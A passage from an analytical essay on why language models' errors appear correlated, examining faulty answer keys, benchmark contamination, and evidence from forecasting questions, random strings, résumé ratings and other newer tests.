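The rows use different baselines, so they don't show that voting helps more with programs than with question answering. The MedMCQA ensemble's error, for instance, was 75% of the mean error of its five members.

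### Faulty answer keys and leaked questions

A faulty answer key can make models appear to share errors, just as mislabelled photographs can. Suppose the key is wrong for 3% of four-option questions, and two models err independently, with their errors spread evenly across the wrong options. If each model gives the true answer 70% of the time, their answers match on 40% of the questions where the key marks both wrong. If each gives the true answer 95% of the time, they match on 89%. Without faulty keys, the match rate would be 33% in both cases.

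Faulty answer keys alone can make models' errors seem more alike as the models improve. This effect is largest when models make few real errors. It is limited in Goel and colleagues' results because they chose benchmarks on which the models still made many.

Contamination, meaning that test questions were in the training data, can also create apparent dependence. Suppose half of the questions have leaked and two models answer all of these correctly. On the other half, each model fails independently on 40%. Over the whole test, each model fails on 20% of questions and both fail on 8%, twice the 4% expected if their failures were independent. Error consistency is 0.25 for the whole test and 0 for the questions that haven't leaked. If a leaked copy contains a wrong answer, models may also learn to repeat it.

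### Evidence from new questions

Most of the evidence for shared errors comes from public benchmarks, where both problems can arise. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues used forecasting questions about events after the models' training, so the models can't have memorised the outcomes. Every combining rule performed at chance. This doesn't show that shared errors caused the failure, because a vote among independent models with 50% accuracy is also right only half the time. The correlation between the models' answers is stronger evidence of shared errors.

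Denisov-Blanch and colleagues also showed models 10,000 random strings of characters and asked them to choose A, B, C or D. Some pairs of models agreed well beyond chance, with a kappa of up to 0.35. Shared knowledge of facts can't explain this agreement, because the strings are random. The test shows that models can respond alike to unfamiliar inputs, but it can't measure how often they fail together, because the questions have no right answers.

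Kim and colleagues' third data set is closer to practical use. Twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, and people rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs. The regression estimate of the correlation between two models' deviations from the human ratings is about 0.65 for models of average accuracy from different companies. The models had no published answer key to memorise, but the human ratings are subjective, and an odd one shifts every model's deviation in the same direction. Even if the human ratings and the models had independent errors of equal variance, the correlation would be 0.5.

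Zerhoudi's comparison has the same weakness in principle, since sampling error in a survey counts as an error of all six models. The typical sampling error was only about 1.6 percentage points, while the models were off by about 20, so it explains little of their shared error. However, the survey results were public, and the models may have been trained on some of them.

The coding experiment used new random inputs, but its specification dates from the 1980s. If solutions to it are online, the agents may have learned the circle mistake from one of them. The Colombian law benchmark is recent, so its questions are less likely to have leaked into training data, unless they come from older published exams. A cleaner test would give the same models old and newly written questions of similar difficulty, with experts checking both answer keys. It would then compare the double fault rate on each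 set with the rate expected if the models' errors were independent.
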